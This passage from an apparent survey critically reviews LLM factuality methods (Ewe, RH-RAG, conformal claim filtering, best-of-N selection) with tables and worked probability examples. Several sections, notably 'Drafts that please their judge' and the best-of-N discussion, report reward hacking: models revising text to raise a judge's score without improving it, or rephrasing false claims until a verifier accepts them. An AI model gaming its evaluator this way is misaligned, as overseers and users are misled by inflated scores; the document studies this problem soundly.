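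The first of the five baselines was the model alone, and the second added ten retrieved passages to the prompt. The third, DRAGIN, retrieves new passages when the model's confidence in a word is low. The fourth, Nest, is a decoding method that draws on 100 retrieved passages. The fifth, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), has the model generate questions about its own draft and revise it. Chen and colleagues ran CoVe with and without retrieval. GPT-4o also compared each answer with the unaided 70B model's answer and chose the more helpful one. A method's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

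| Llama 3.1 70B | LongFact F1 | Fava F1 | AlpacaFact F1 | Biography F1 | Win rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 | – |
| With retrieval | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 37–49% |
| DRAGIN | 71.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 42.8 | 32–38% |
| Nest | 63.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 | 41.5 | 9–30% |
| CoVe with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 | 23–32% |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 50% |

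In the table, Ewe beats the model alone by 3.1 to 12.6 points and the model with retrieval by 0.9 to 5.9. The abstract reports a gain of 2 to 6 points, which is closer to the second comparison, although the introduction describes it as a gain over the base model. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 2 to 10 points, which did match its results against the base model. Between the two versions, the retrieval baseline on LongFact rose from 64.6 to 72.7, and Ewe's lead over it fell from 6.1 points to 3.2.

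With the 8B model, Ewe again came first on all four sets, but it beat the best alternative by at most 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model uses the feedback less well and may replace one false sentence with another.

Ewe matched the unaided model on helpfulness on every dataset, whereas the judge found answers less helpful when passages were added to the prompt. On Fava, the model with retrieval won only 37% of comparisons. However, if Ewe's answers were noticeably more accurate and otherwise just as good, one would expect the judge to prefer them. Either GPT-4o, the judge, didn't detect the added accuracy or something else in the answers offset it.

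### What the feedback contributes

One test in the paper compares different kinds of feedback on 50 LongFact prompts with the 70B model, with precision and recall reported separately. The checker can put three things into memory: passages showing that a claim is wrong, passages showing that a claim is right, and an instruction to avoid the statements that failed.

| Setup | Precision | Estimated recall | F1 |
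|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.8 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| With retrieval | 70.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 |
| Ewe, rewriting without feedback text | 70.8 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Ewe, all three kinds of feedback | 78.1 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Ewe, best combination (two kinds) | 72.1 | 79.4 | 74.8 |

Ordinary retrieval accounts for 7.0 of the 9.3 points between the first row and the last. Pausing, refreshing the memory and rewriting failed sentences add 0.5, and the checker's feedback adds the other 1.8. The choice of documents to search made a larger difference than the feedback. Ewe scored 67.9 on LongFact with Wikipedia alone and 74.8 with Wikipedia and C4 together. These small tests are not very stable, though. On AlpacaFact, C4 was more useful than Wikipedia in the paper's first version but less useful in the revised version.

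Using all three kinds of feedback gave the highest precision in the test, but recall was 6.9 points lower than with the best combination and also lower than with retrieval alone.

Supporting passages worked better than an instruction that listed the failed claims and asked the model to leave them out. The model sometimes rephrased the instruction, repeated the false claim, and added "(Note: This is a nonfactual claim and may not be accurate.)" The instruction shows the model the false statement but gives it nothing to write instead. A passage about humidity gives the model something true to write, as does the Formula 1 loop when it supplies the correct pit lap.

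### The same verifier inside and outside the loop

As in the Formula 1 loop, the same verifier (here VeriScore) guides the writing and scores the result. This can inflate the measured gain even if the model never learns to exploit the verifier.

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and the verifier passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The verifier passes 69 claims. If the model replaces the 31 failed claims with new ones that are no better on average, about 85 of the 100 claims are true, but the same verifier passes about 90. The measured gain is 21 points and the real gain is 15, because the verifier again passes the false claims it passed the first time.

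The feedback test suggests that this effect was small in Ewe. When the model rewrote failed sentences without seeing the checker's feedback, precision was 70.8%, compared with 70.7% for retrieval alone. Presumably a model with much the same information tends to repeat its mistake. The feedback could introduce a different bias, because it consists of Google results, the same kind of evidence used for the final score. A claim copied from a mistaken snippet will pass both checks. The paper reports no score from a second automatic verifier, which might have revealed such errors.

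Six people judged whether individual sentences from Ewe and from the retrieval baseline were factual, using web searches if they were unsure. They made 120 judgements, of which Chen and colleagues excluded 25 because the annotator could not decide. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.61 between people and VeriScore on the baseline's sentences and 0.65 on Ewe's. Chen and colleagues conclude that using VeriScore during generation actually made the answers more factual.

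The evaluation addresses the right worry, since agreement should fall if the verifier were accepting false sentences from Ewe. But 95 judgements across two systems are very few, and a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. The sampling also makes the problem harder to detect. Chen and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences with no failed claims, one failed claim, and so on. A false sentence that passed every check would be in the first group, which made up only part of the sample. Because they fixed this mix in advance, the judgements also can't show whether Ewe's answers contain fewer errors than the baseline's. That would have required people to check whole answers from both systems.

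### Why omissions go unnoticed

Ewe can check only the sentences the model has written. An answer about caring for a plant could cover humidity, light and soil, never mention watering, and still pass every check. Ewe has no list of topics the answer should cover, so the omission would not cause it to pause.

Recall still rose in the feedback test, from 75.6% with retrieval alone to 79.4%. This is the K-based estimate, so the increase means only that the answers contained more supported claims. Fresh passages probably help by giving the model more to write about, and a rewritten sentence may contain supported claims where the old one had none. But Ewe searches for passages using the question and the latest sentence, so they tend to add detail on whatever the model is already discussing. Measuring whether Ewe omits fewer important facts would require a list of expected facts, such as the ones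 Liu and colleagues compiled for FactRBench.

### Deciding when to check

Earlier systems also interrupted the model as it wrote, but they used different signals. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model draft its next sentence. If the model gave any word in the draft a low probability, FLARE uses the draft to search for new passages and has the model write the sentence again. FLARE has no fact-checker, so it keeps a false sentence if no word in it has a low probability. Chen and colleagues describe FLARE as a special case of Ewe with one memory unit and word probabilities in place of the fact-checker.

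Self-RAG, from Asai and colleagues, trains the model to signal when it needs evidence. The system then retrieves several passages and writes one candidate continuation from each. A critic model rates whether each candidate is relevant, useful and supported by its passage, and these ratings determine what enters the answer. Self-RAG selects among alternatives and requires extra training, while Ewe repairs a single sentence without extra training. Ewe's baselines included neither Self-RAG nor FLARE, but they did include DRAGIN, a refinement of FLARE.

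The errors a system can fix depend on when it intervenes. Huang observes that once a model has named the wrong person, adjusting its later word choices may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. If the system goes back to before the name, the model can choose another. Ewe can do this within a sentence, but if a wrong name passed the check in an earlier sentence, later sentences will continue from it.

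Checking every sentence is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues report in *VeriFastScore* that metrics such as VeriScore can take more than 100 seconds for one response. Ewe does much the same work while the reader waits. The median LongFact answer contained 55 claims, each of which needs its own search, and Ewe also checks the claims in sentences it deletes. Chen and colleagues give no timings and say only that Ewe is not significantly slower than DRAGIN or FLARE. Rajendhran and colleagues speed up checking by training an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims together.

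Another way to save time is to check only doubtful sentences. Chen and colleagues tried this with two signals, the lowest word probability in a sentence and its average entropy, which measures how evenly the model's predictions are spread over possible next words. With a well-chosen threshold, either signal gave a higher F1 with fewer checks than checking at fixed intervals. They compared the thresholds on the same 50 prompts they used to report the result, so the advantage may be smaller on new prompts.

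Several later fact-checking programs also focus on uncertain claims. Wan and colleagues' program makes a preliminary judgement of each claim and searches the web only if its confidence is below a threshold. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by the person or thing they concern and searches if any claim in the group has medium or low confidence, so one search can serve several claims. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) first uses a small verifier to estimate the probability that a given document supports each claim. It searches the web only for unclear cases, and if the web conflicts with the document, it labels the claim uncertain. *Think Right, Not More* reports that reserving extra reasoning for complex numerical claims was 1.8 times as efficient as applying it to all of them.

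These programs evaluate finished text. FACTOR, a decoding-time method from June 2026, applies the same idea during generation by checking uncertain claims more heavily and re-ranking candidates. Re-ranking could help with a weakness of Ewe's single rewrite, because a system that compares candidates can keep the original when the new version is worse. All of these methods depend on reliable confidence estimates. If a model assigns high confidence to a common misconception, a program that skips high-confidence claims will not check it.

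Huang argues that researchers should match the budget of tokens or time when they compare methods that revisit their errors with an ordinary single pass, which can't correct its errors. Ewe's retrieval baseline wrote each answer once. With the same number of searches and checks as Ewe, it could have written several answers and kept the one with the best VeriScore, which might have reduced Ewe's lead of 0.9 to 5.9 points.

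## Revising a finished draft against retrieved evidence

Many fact-checking systems run only after the model has finished a draft or a section of one. They can then check many claims together and search again for evidence on those that fail. But like Ewe, most have no list of the facts the text should contain, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. *RH-RAG* (Singh, August 2026) is a typical example. It writes long reports about confidential documents, using models small enough to run on an organisation's own machines.

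### From failed claims to new searches

In RH-RAG, one model first reads summaries of the source documents and writes an outline with search keywords for each section. A second model then drafts the sections one at a time from the passages retrieved with those keywords.

When a section is finished, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model extracts its claims, ignoring purely transitional sentences. For each claim, the program retrieves five passages and gives them to an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, which labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. If at least 80% of the claims are supported, the program accepts the section. Otherwise it turns each failed claim into a search query, retrieves more passages, and has a model rewrite the failed claims while leaving the rest alone. The loop runs up to three times per section.

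The second search is the best part of the design. A true claim can fail verification only because the first search missed the right passage, and Ewe's results suggest that new evidence also helps a model correct false claims. If the second search finds nothing useful, the model is prompted to remove or weaken the claim.

Singh calls the supported share of a section's claims its "coverage", but this fraction is precision and doesn't depend on what the section leaves out. Suppose a section makes ten claims and seven are supported. Its score is 0.7, so it fails. If the model corrects one unsupported claim, the score rises to 0.8 and the section passes. If the model instead deletes two unsupported claims, which requires no new evidence, the score rises further, to 7/8, or 0.875.

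Nothing in the loop detects omissions. The planning prompt calls for sections that together cover the topic, but no later step compares the text with the plan, which could have served as a rough checklist.

### How much the checker adds

Singh tested RH-RAG on 170 queries about 60 documents (classic books, financial reports and US court cases) and scored the results with two automatic measures of faithfulness. SummaC uses an entailment model to compare sentences with the source, and AlignScore compares larger pieces of text. The table gives the results with Mistral as the writer.

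| System | Literary SummaC | Literary AlignScore | Financial SummaC | Financial AlignScore | Legal SummaC | Legal AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 40.9 | 72.9 | 41.4 | 72.4 | 40.2 | 71.2 |
| Two-level retrieval | 46.3 | 71.3 | 43.2 | 73.1 | 44.7 | 72.6 |
| RH-RAG without the checker | 41.7 | 73.3 | 42.8 | 74.2 | 41.4 | 73.7 |
| Full RH-RAG | 47.6 | 76.7 | 48.7 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 78.3 |

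The checker raises SummaC scores by about six points and AlignScore by three to five. Both gains are on measures other than the loop's own verifier, a test that was never applied to the Formula 1 loop or Ewe. However, SummaC is closely related to that verifier, so the AlignScore gain is more convincing.

Part of the SummaC gain makes up for an earlier loss. Without the checker, RH-RAG scores lower than plain two-level retrieval in all three subjects, so planning and writing in sections seem to have made the text less faithful by this measure. The table contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that every stage improved both scores. Compared with two-level retrieval, the full system gains only 1.3 points of SummaC on books, but 5.5 on financial reports.

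Both measures score only what the text contains. Singh doesn't report the reports' length or number of claims, so a checker that mostly deleted text could have produced the same results. GPT-4o also rated the writing slightly higher with the checker, but it was judging coherence, relevance and quality, not completeness.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 improved both faithfulness scores a little more, but in the legal documents the entailment model also began to reject valid claims because the retrieved passages worded them differently. Rewriting these claims needlessly sometimes made the text less fluent. Singh suggests stricter thresholds for technical subjects, but the legal results seem to support the opposite.

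The paper includes one full report, a guide to financial independence based on *Rich Dad Poor Dad*. The report is very repetitive. The advice to surround oneself with the right people appears in section after section, and the text occasionally slips into the first person ("my dad always said"), presumably because the model is copying the book. One sample proves little, but a check of this kind is easy to pass by copying the source or repeating a claim that is already supported.

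### Editing only on strong evidence

RH-RAG rewrites any claim that lacks support. A more cautious corrector, also from August 2026, edits a news summary only where the evidence contradicts it (Xie and Ni, 2026, *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*).

Qwen-Plus lists up to ten claims from the draft. For each one, the program collects the first 2,000 characters of the news article, three Wikipedia introductions and five web results. Two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If their average rating is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus changes the words at fault and copies everything else. The process repeats for up to three rounds.

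When the program finds no evidence about a claim, the claim gets exactly 0.5 and stays in the draft, so an invented detail that no source mentions can stay too. RH-RAG would probably remove it, along with some true details that its search failed to confirm.

Xie and Ni tested the corrector on 100 summaries, 57 of which contained an error made by changing a few words. The average factuality rating rose from 81 to 82. The corrector left the 43 faithful summaries alone, but it also left most of the errors. For the 57 false summaries, the rating rose from 67 to 69, and the probability of contradiction estimated by a separate entailment model fell from 72% to 69%. When Llama 3.3 replaced Qwen-Plus, the corrector made no edits and the scores hardly changed. This result mainly shows that the earlier edits had little effect, although Xie and Ni present it as robustness.

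They also report a 22-point lead over RARR, an older corrector that scored 60 in another paper. Since uncorrected drafts score 81 in their own test, the two papers' numbers are probably not comparable.

Three people compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and their average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. On a 100-point scale, that would be a gain of nine points, compared with one point from the automatic judge. The larger gain is harder to explain because the corrector changes only a small fraction of summaries, so most of the pairs should have been identical.

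This corrector has no test for omissions, so it would leave a summary of an election report unchanged if the summary never mentioned the winner. It replaces words rather than deleting claims, so it should lose little of the draft's existing content.

Kestrel (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about images, requires stronger evidence before it changes an answer. It turns each question into claims about an object's existence, number, colour or position. An image program marks the objects, and Kestrel converts the result into short written evidence, such as a count. A judge model then labels each claim and cites the evidence. Kestrel changes the answer only if the judge cites evidence and its reported confidence reaches a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Otherwise, Kestrel keeps the answer and collects more evidence.

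The benchmark has known answers, so scoring doesn't depend on another model. The unaided model answered 87.37% of 9,000 questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.28% after one round and 89.45% after two. Only 477 questions went to a third round, for which the paper reports 89.34%.

Most of the gain came from the image program. Removing it lowered accuracy to 87.58%, almost the starting level, while removing the rule that demands strong evidence left accuracy at 89.30%, a difference of about 14 questions from the full system. New information evidently helped the model much more than rechecking its own answer did. The full process takes 24 times as long as answering directly.

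Kestrel takes its claims from the question, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can't leave anything out. If asked to describe the whole picture, Kestrel would need another way to decide what belongs in the answer.

### Looking for gaps before writing

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, October 2025) looks for missing information before the model writes an answer. The model first turns the question into a checklist of required findings. One of the paper's examples asks in which city the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code was buried. The checklist needs the scientist's name and the place of burial. If the first search confirms only that the scientist was Alan Turing, the model records the burial place as a gap and writes a new query for it. The model writes the answer once the checklist is complete or after three rounds.

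Here a model infers the list of facts from the question. This suits questions that imply which facts an answer should include. A request to write about Alan Turing implies much less, so the model would have to choose the important facts itself.

Even on suitable questions, FAIR-RAG had trouble judging when the evidence was complete. Its judgment was right 72% to 83% of the time on three sets of questions that require several facts, and 54% of the time on TriviaQA, which has simpler factual questions. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, errors in this judgment caused 24.5%, some because the model stopped searching too early. In another 31%, the system found the right evidence but the model misused it. FAIR-RAG doesn't compare the finished answer with the checklist, so it doesn't catch facts that were found but left out of the answer.

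When a judge model ranked the answers to each question, the best answers on the harder datasets came after two or three rounds, and a fourth round made them worse. On TriviaQA, every extra round made the answers worse. Aghajani Asl and colleagues attribute the decline to loosely related passages that later searches bring in. But the decline depends partly on the measure, since on HotpotQA, one of the harder datasets, word overlap with the reference answers rose slightly in the fourth round, from 0.447 to 0.456.

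### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Loops that revise rejected claims have a limit that simple probability can show. Suppose a text has a gap, and the model fills it with a fresh claim at each attempt. The claim is true with probability p. The verifier accepts true claims at rate t and false ones at rate a. An attempt then has three possible outcomes: an accepted true claim, with probability pt; an accepted false claim, with probability (1 − p)a; or a rejection, after which the model tries again with the same odds. The number of attempts therefore makes no difference to the quality of what the verifier finally accepts:

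probability that an accepted claim is true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

A fairly good verifier might accept 90% of true claims (t = 0.9) and 10% of false ones (a = 0.1). If 60% of the model's claims are true, an accepted claim is true with probability 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. If only 10% are true, the probability is 0.09/0.18, or 0.50. In both cases, precision as measured by the verifier is 100%, because the final text contains only claims it accepted.

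Real texts mix easy and hard gaps. Suppose a text has 100 gaps, 80 easy (p = 0.6) and 20 hard (p = 0.1). On average, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Gaps filled in this round | Filled with true claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 22.4 | 19.6 | 87% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 83% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 51% |

The easy gaps fill quickly, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left. After three rounds, 17 gaps remain, of which 11 are hard. The text has 45 true claims and 5 false ones after the first round, and about 84 true and 16 false if the loop continues until every gap is full. The extra false claims may be acceptable in a first draft that someone will edit, but probably not in a medical record.

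*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that when a verifier is imperfect, resampling can raise accuracy only up to a ceiling, whatever the budget. The paper studies computer programs checked by imperfect tests, where resampling can't lower the probability that a test passes a faulty program. It also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

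The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each new claim is a fresh draw and the verifier's mistakes on one attempt are unrelated to its mistakes on the next. Real loops break this assumption. A model may repeat its error, as Ewe seemed to when it rewrote sentences without feedback. It may also rephrase the false statement until the verifier accepts it, which in effect raises a. But new evidence can raise p, which is the main argument for searching again between attempts, as RH-RAG does.

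*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same ceiling for systems that write several complete answers and submit one that the verifier accepts. The paper also measures how much difficulty varies between problems. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B answers correctly in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

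Verifiers share errors too. A third of the wrong answers to another set, MATH-500, were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judge models. Adding jurors to a jury like Xie and Ni's helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that majority voting lowers the precision ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

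### Drafts that please their judge

In the derivation, the model learns nothing about the verifier, but a revision loop often tells the model what the verifier penalized. The model can respond to that feedback without improving the text, which researchers usually call reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, July 2024) showed that this can happen without any training.

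Pan and colleagues started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both author and judge. As judge, it scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and gave advice, and as author, it revised the essay. This cycle ran five times. The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays against the same rubric. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

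With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later and the gap narrowed. Both models are old now, and two models are too few to show that stronger ones are safer.

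Pan and colleagues also gave the author and the judge each either one or three earlier rounds as context. With GPT-3.5, when both had the same number, the judge's scores drifted from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A copy of the judge that was given each essay without any history stayed close to the human scores throughout. In a revision loop, even the same model can therefore provide a useful second check if it has no part in the revision.

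An essay score is an overall opinion that no document can confirm. A claim verifier has the narrower task of comparing a claim with evidence, so style alone should be less likely to sway it. The entailment model in RH-RAG also receives only a claim and some passages, much like the judge with no history. But the author still receives the list of failed claims and can pass the check by making claims vague.

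*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (July 2026) tested whether a judge's scores are precise enough to steer revision. A model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised the result for eight rounds on a judge's advice. A fixed formula compared every version with the correct table, which neither the model nor the judge saw. The judge gave equal scores to 37.5% to 49.1% of the pairs of different versions. Even when the formula showed a clear difference in quality, 23.6% to 42.2% of pairs tied. A loop can't reliably keep the better version if its judge gives equal scores this often.

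Revision can also make a text worse without misleading the reviewer. In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, September 2026), Llama 3.1 summarised interviews with witnesses to crimes. GPT-4o mini reviewed the summaries against the transcripts in the roles of police officer, inspector and senior inspector, and its instructions included looking for missing details. The table shows the reviewer's score and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries.

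| Rounds of revision | Events: reviewer | Events: ROUGE-1 | Facts: reviewer | Facts: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.25 | 42.81 | 69.17 | 37.81 |
| 1 | 86.06 | 44.94 | 81.62 | 42.87 |
| 2 | 84.98 | 43.99 | 80.67 | 40.53 |
| 3 | 84.56 | 42.58 | 79.75 | 38.54 |

The first round raised both scores, although the reviewer's score rose so much partly because the same reviewer guided and graded the work. Both scores fell from the second round on. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the summaries became less detailed and picked up irrelevant material, perhaps because the first round had already captured what mattered. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the judge's scores did not show the decline, but here the reviewer's score did, so the system could have avoided the loss by keeping the first revision.

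For a third type of summary, describing the people involved, ROUGE-1 seems to fall much more steeply, from 40.46 to 27.35. But the paper reports the same four overlap scores for a different version of the system, so this may be a copying error. The reviewer's score for these summaries did not change in the second round.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Instead of revising one draft, a system can write N drafts and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The drafts are not written in response to the verifier's feedback, but selecting by score creates a similar problem. If ten drafts are equally good and the verifier wrongly accepts a false claim in one of them, that draft gets the highest score and the system keeps it.

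*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking as occurring when, beyond some point, stronger selection keeps raising the verifier's score while true quality falls. Generating more drafts helps at first because some are better, but eventually the verifier's errors begin to determine which draft is selected. Iyengar's analysis adds that best-of-N depends on the verifier's accuracy at the very top of its scale, which can be poor even if the verifier is accurate on average.

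The same pattern appears in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) found that larger values of N increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Choosing at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, reduces the effect of any one inflated score. This helped modestly, but no single setting worked best for both safety and task success. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reviews related remedies, including rules that choose more cautiously depending on how the highest scores are distributed.

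Best-of-N has one natural safeguard because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it can only return something that the original model already writes. If one draft in a thousand contains a phrase that wrongly raises the verifier's score, a batch of ten drafts has about a 1% chance of including such a phrase, and a batch of a thousand has about a 63% chance. Selection doesn't change the model, so the phrase is just as rare in the next batch, whereas reinforcement learning can make it common.

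## Deleting, hedging or blurring doubtful claims

When a model or a verifier doubts a claim, a system can keep the claim, delete it, add a warning or make it vaguer. The best choice depends on how the system scores the answer, because precision, F1 and an all-or-nothing reward set very different standards for including a claim.

### When an uncertain claim is worth including

Suppose an answer makes T claims, S of them are supported, and the question has N relevant facts. If each supported claim states a different relevant fact, recall is S/N and F1 simplifies to

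F1 = 2S / (T + N)

Now add one relevant claim that has a probability p of being true, and assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. T rises by one and S rises by p on average, so the expected F1 is 2(S + p)/(T + 1 + N). This is an improvement if

p > S / (T + N)

which is half the current F1. The same calculation for precision gives p > S/T, the current precision. An all-or-nothing reward pays 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. The extra claim multiplies its expected value by p, so an uncertain claim can never raise it.

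If a question has ten relevant facts and an answer makes four claims, all correct, F1 is 8/14, or 0.57, so the threshold for a fifth claim is 0.29. The table shows the average result if the fifth claim has a 40% chance of being true.

| Objective | Four correct claims | With the fifth claim |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 1.00 | 0.40 |

F1 can reward a claim that is more likely false than true. Adding a relevant claim raises expected F1 if the claim's chance of being true exceeds half the answer's current F1, so the threshold is never above 50% and is lowest for poor answers. An answer with an F1 of 0.2, for example, gains from any relevant claim with more than a 10% chance of being true. The weakest models therefore have the most to gain from guessing. F1@K measures recall against a fixed number of claims, K, and the same threshold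 applies until the answer contains K supported claims. After that, estimated recall cannot rise, so a new claim helps only if its chance of being true exceeds roughly the current precision.

Each threshold also implies how much weight a false claim carries relative to a true one. If a true claim adds u₁ to an answer's value and a false one subtracts u₂, a system should include a claim when p is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂), as *Only Say What You Know* derives in an appendix. By this rule, a threshold of 0.29 means that a false claim subtracts only 0.4 times what a true one adds. That may be fine for a list of ideas to look into, but someone reading about drug doses would presumably want errors to carry far more weight.

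### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

Another approach is to choose an acceptable error rate first, then delete as many claims as needed to reach it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a threshold.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims, and a program scores each claim. The most successful scoring method has GPT-4 write five more answers and counts how many contain the claim. The program sets a score threshold using calibration answers whose claims people have labeled true or false. It then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text.

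Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the target is 80%. For each answer, the program notes the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if no claim is false. In ascending order, these scores are 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.90. With n calibration answers and a target of 1 − α, the program multiplies n + 1 by 1 − α, rounds up, and takes the score in that position. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so it takes the eighth score, 0.70, and deletes every claim with that score or lower.

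The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim. If the new answer is of the same kind as the other nine, this claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those positions, the score is below 0.70, so the threshold removes every false claim from the answer.

With probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is supported. This guarantee requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this condition, but it fails if users start asking about something else. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) addresses this problem by adjusting the threshold after each user's reaction, though its system accepts or refuses whole answers.

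The probability is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it can be lower for a particular topic or set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half to calibrate and test the method, the success rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also depends on the labels being right and on GPT-4 not altering any claims when it joins them.

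The proof doesn't require good scores. The guarantee would hold even if the program assigned them at random, but the program would then have to delete far more true claims to remove the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the threshold can be so high that the answer is uninformative or empty.

In their own tests on biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions from Google users, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, deleting a tenth did the same.

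One of their examples shows a drawback that these percentages don't measure. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and explained that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. Each remaining statement may be true, but the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

### Empty answers that meet the target

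An answer without claims contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how often this happens when a system searches for evidence in several steps. At a 95% target, 97.20% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to HotpotQA questions were fully supported, but only 10.80% of responses contained any claims.

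With the filter, about 89 of every 100 responses were empty, 8 contained only supported claims, and 3 still contained an unsupported claim. Without it, at least 55 in 100 responses were fully supported for every combination of model and dataset that Rehman and Yeh tried. The filter met its target mostly by discarding good answers along with bad ones.

| Target | Responses with any claims | Claims kept | Non-empty responses fully supported |
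|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.80% | 53.44% | 76.91% |
| 85% | 65.73% | 38.19% | 81.61% |
| 90% | 51.80% | 27.86% | 83.82% |
| 92.5% | 32.47% | 16.14% | 85.07% |
| 95% | 10.80% | 5.16% | 78.48% |

Raising the target from 92.5% to 95% removed two thirds of the remaining answers and left the rest less reliable than before.

The size of the calibration set explains part of this. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled responses, and 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores. A single false claim with an unusually high score can therefore raise the threshold enough to empty nearly every answer. A larger calibration set would make the threshold depend less on one response.

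It would not improve the scores, which seem to be the bigger problem. They measure how closely a retrieved passage resembles both the question and the claim, and a false claim can easily resemble the passage it misreports. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, between 70% and 74% of non-empty responses were fully supported at every target, so stricter filtering barely separated true claims from false ones. The same scores worked much better on TriviaQA, where 48.43% of responses still had content at the 95% target and 95.05% of those were fully supported.

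The study used only 60 questions per dataset, and each model labelled the claims in its own answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that a large share of responses were empty is more reliable, because it does not depend on judging whether the remaining claims are true.

A single threshold also applies the same strictness to every topic. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found that, with a target of 80%, Mistral 7B reached 85.60% on questions about inventions but only 73.34% on landmarks. Their adaptive version trains a small network on one set of labelled answers to predict how strict the filter should be from a prompt's wording. It then calibrates the result on a second set, so the overall guarantee still holds. With this version, the two topics reached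 81.03% and 79.04%, and the average distance from the target over eight topics fell from 3.60 to 0.87 points.

However, the adaptive version recovered very little content. It kept 3.73 claims per answer, compared with 3.66 for the single threshold, and deleted 82.0% of the correct claims, compared with 82.2%. It spread the deletions more fairly across topics but barely reduced their number. Here too, the claim scores seem to be the limiting factor. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures for picking out false claims in Mistral's answers. The best reached only 0.360 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random scores reached 0.189.

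### An all-or-nothing reward in training

Training can change what a model writes, whereas a filter edits the answer afterwards. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models using GRPO and a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). For each response, the program retrieves eight passages, and a larger model compares them with the whole response without splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

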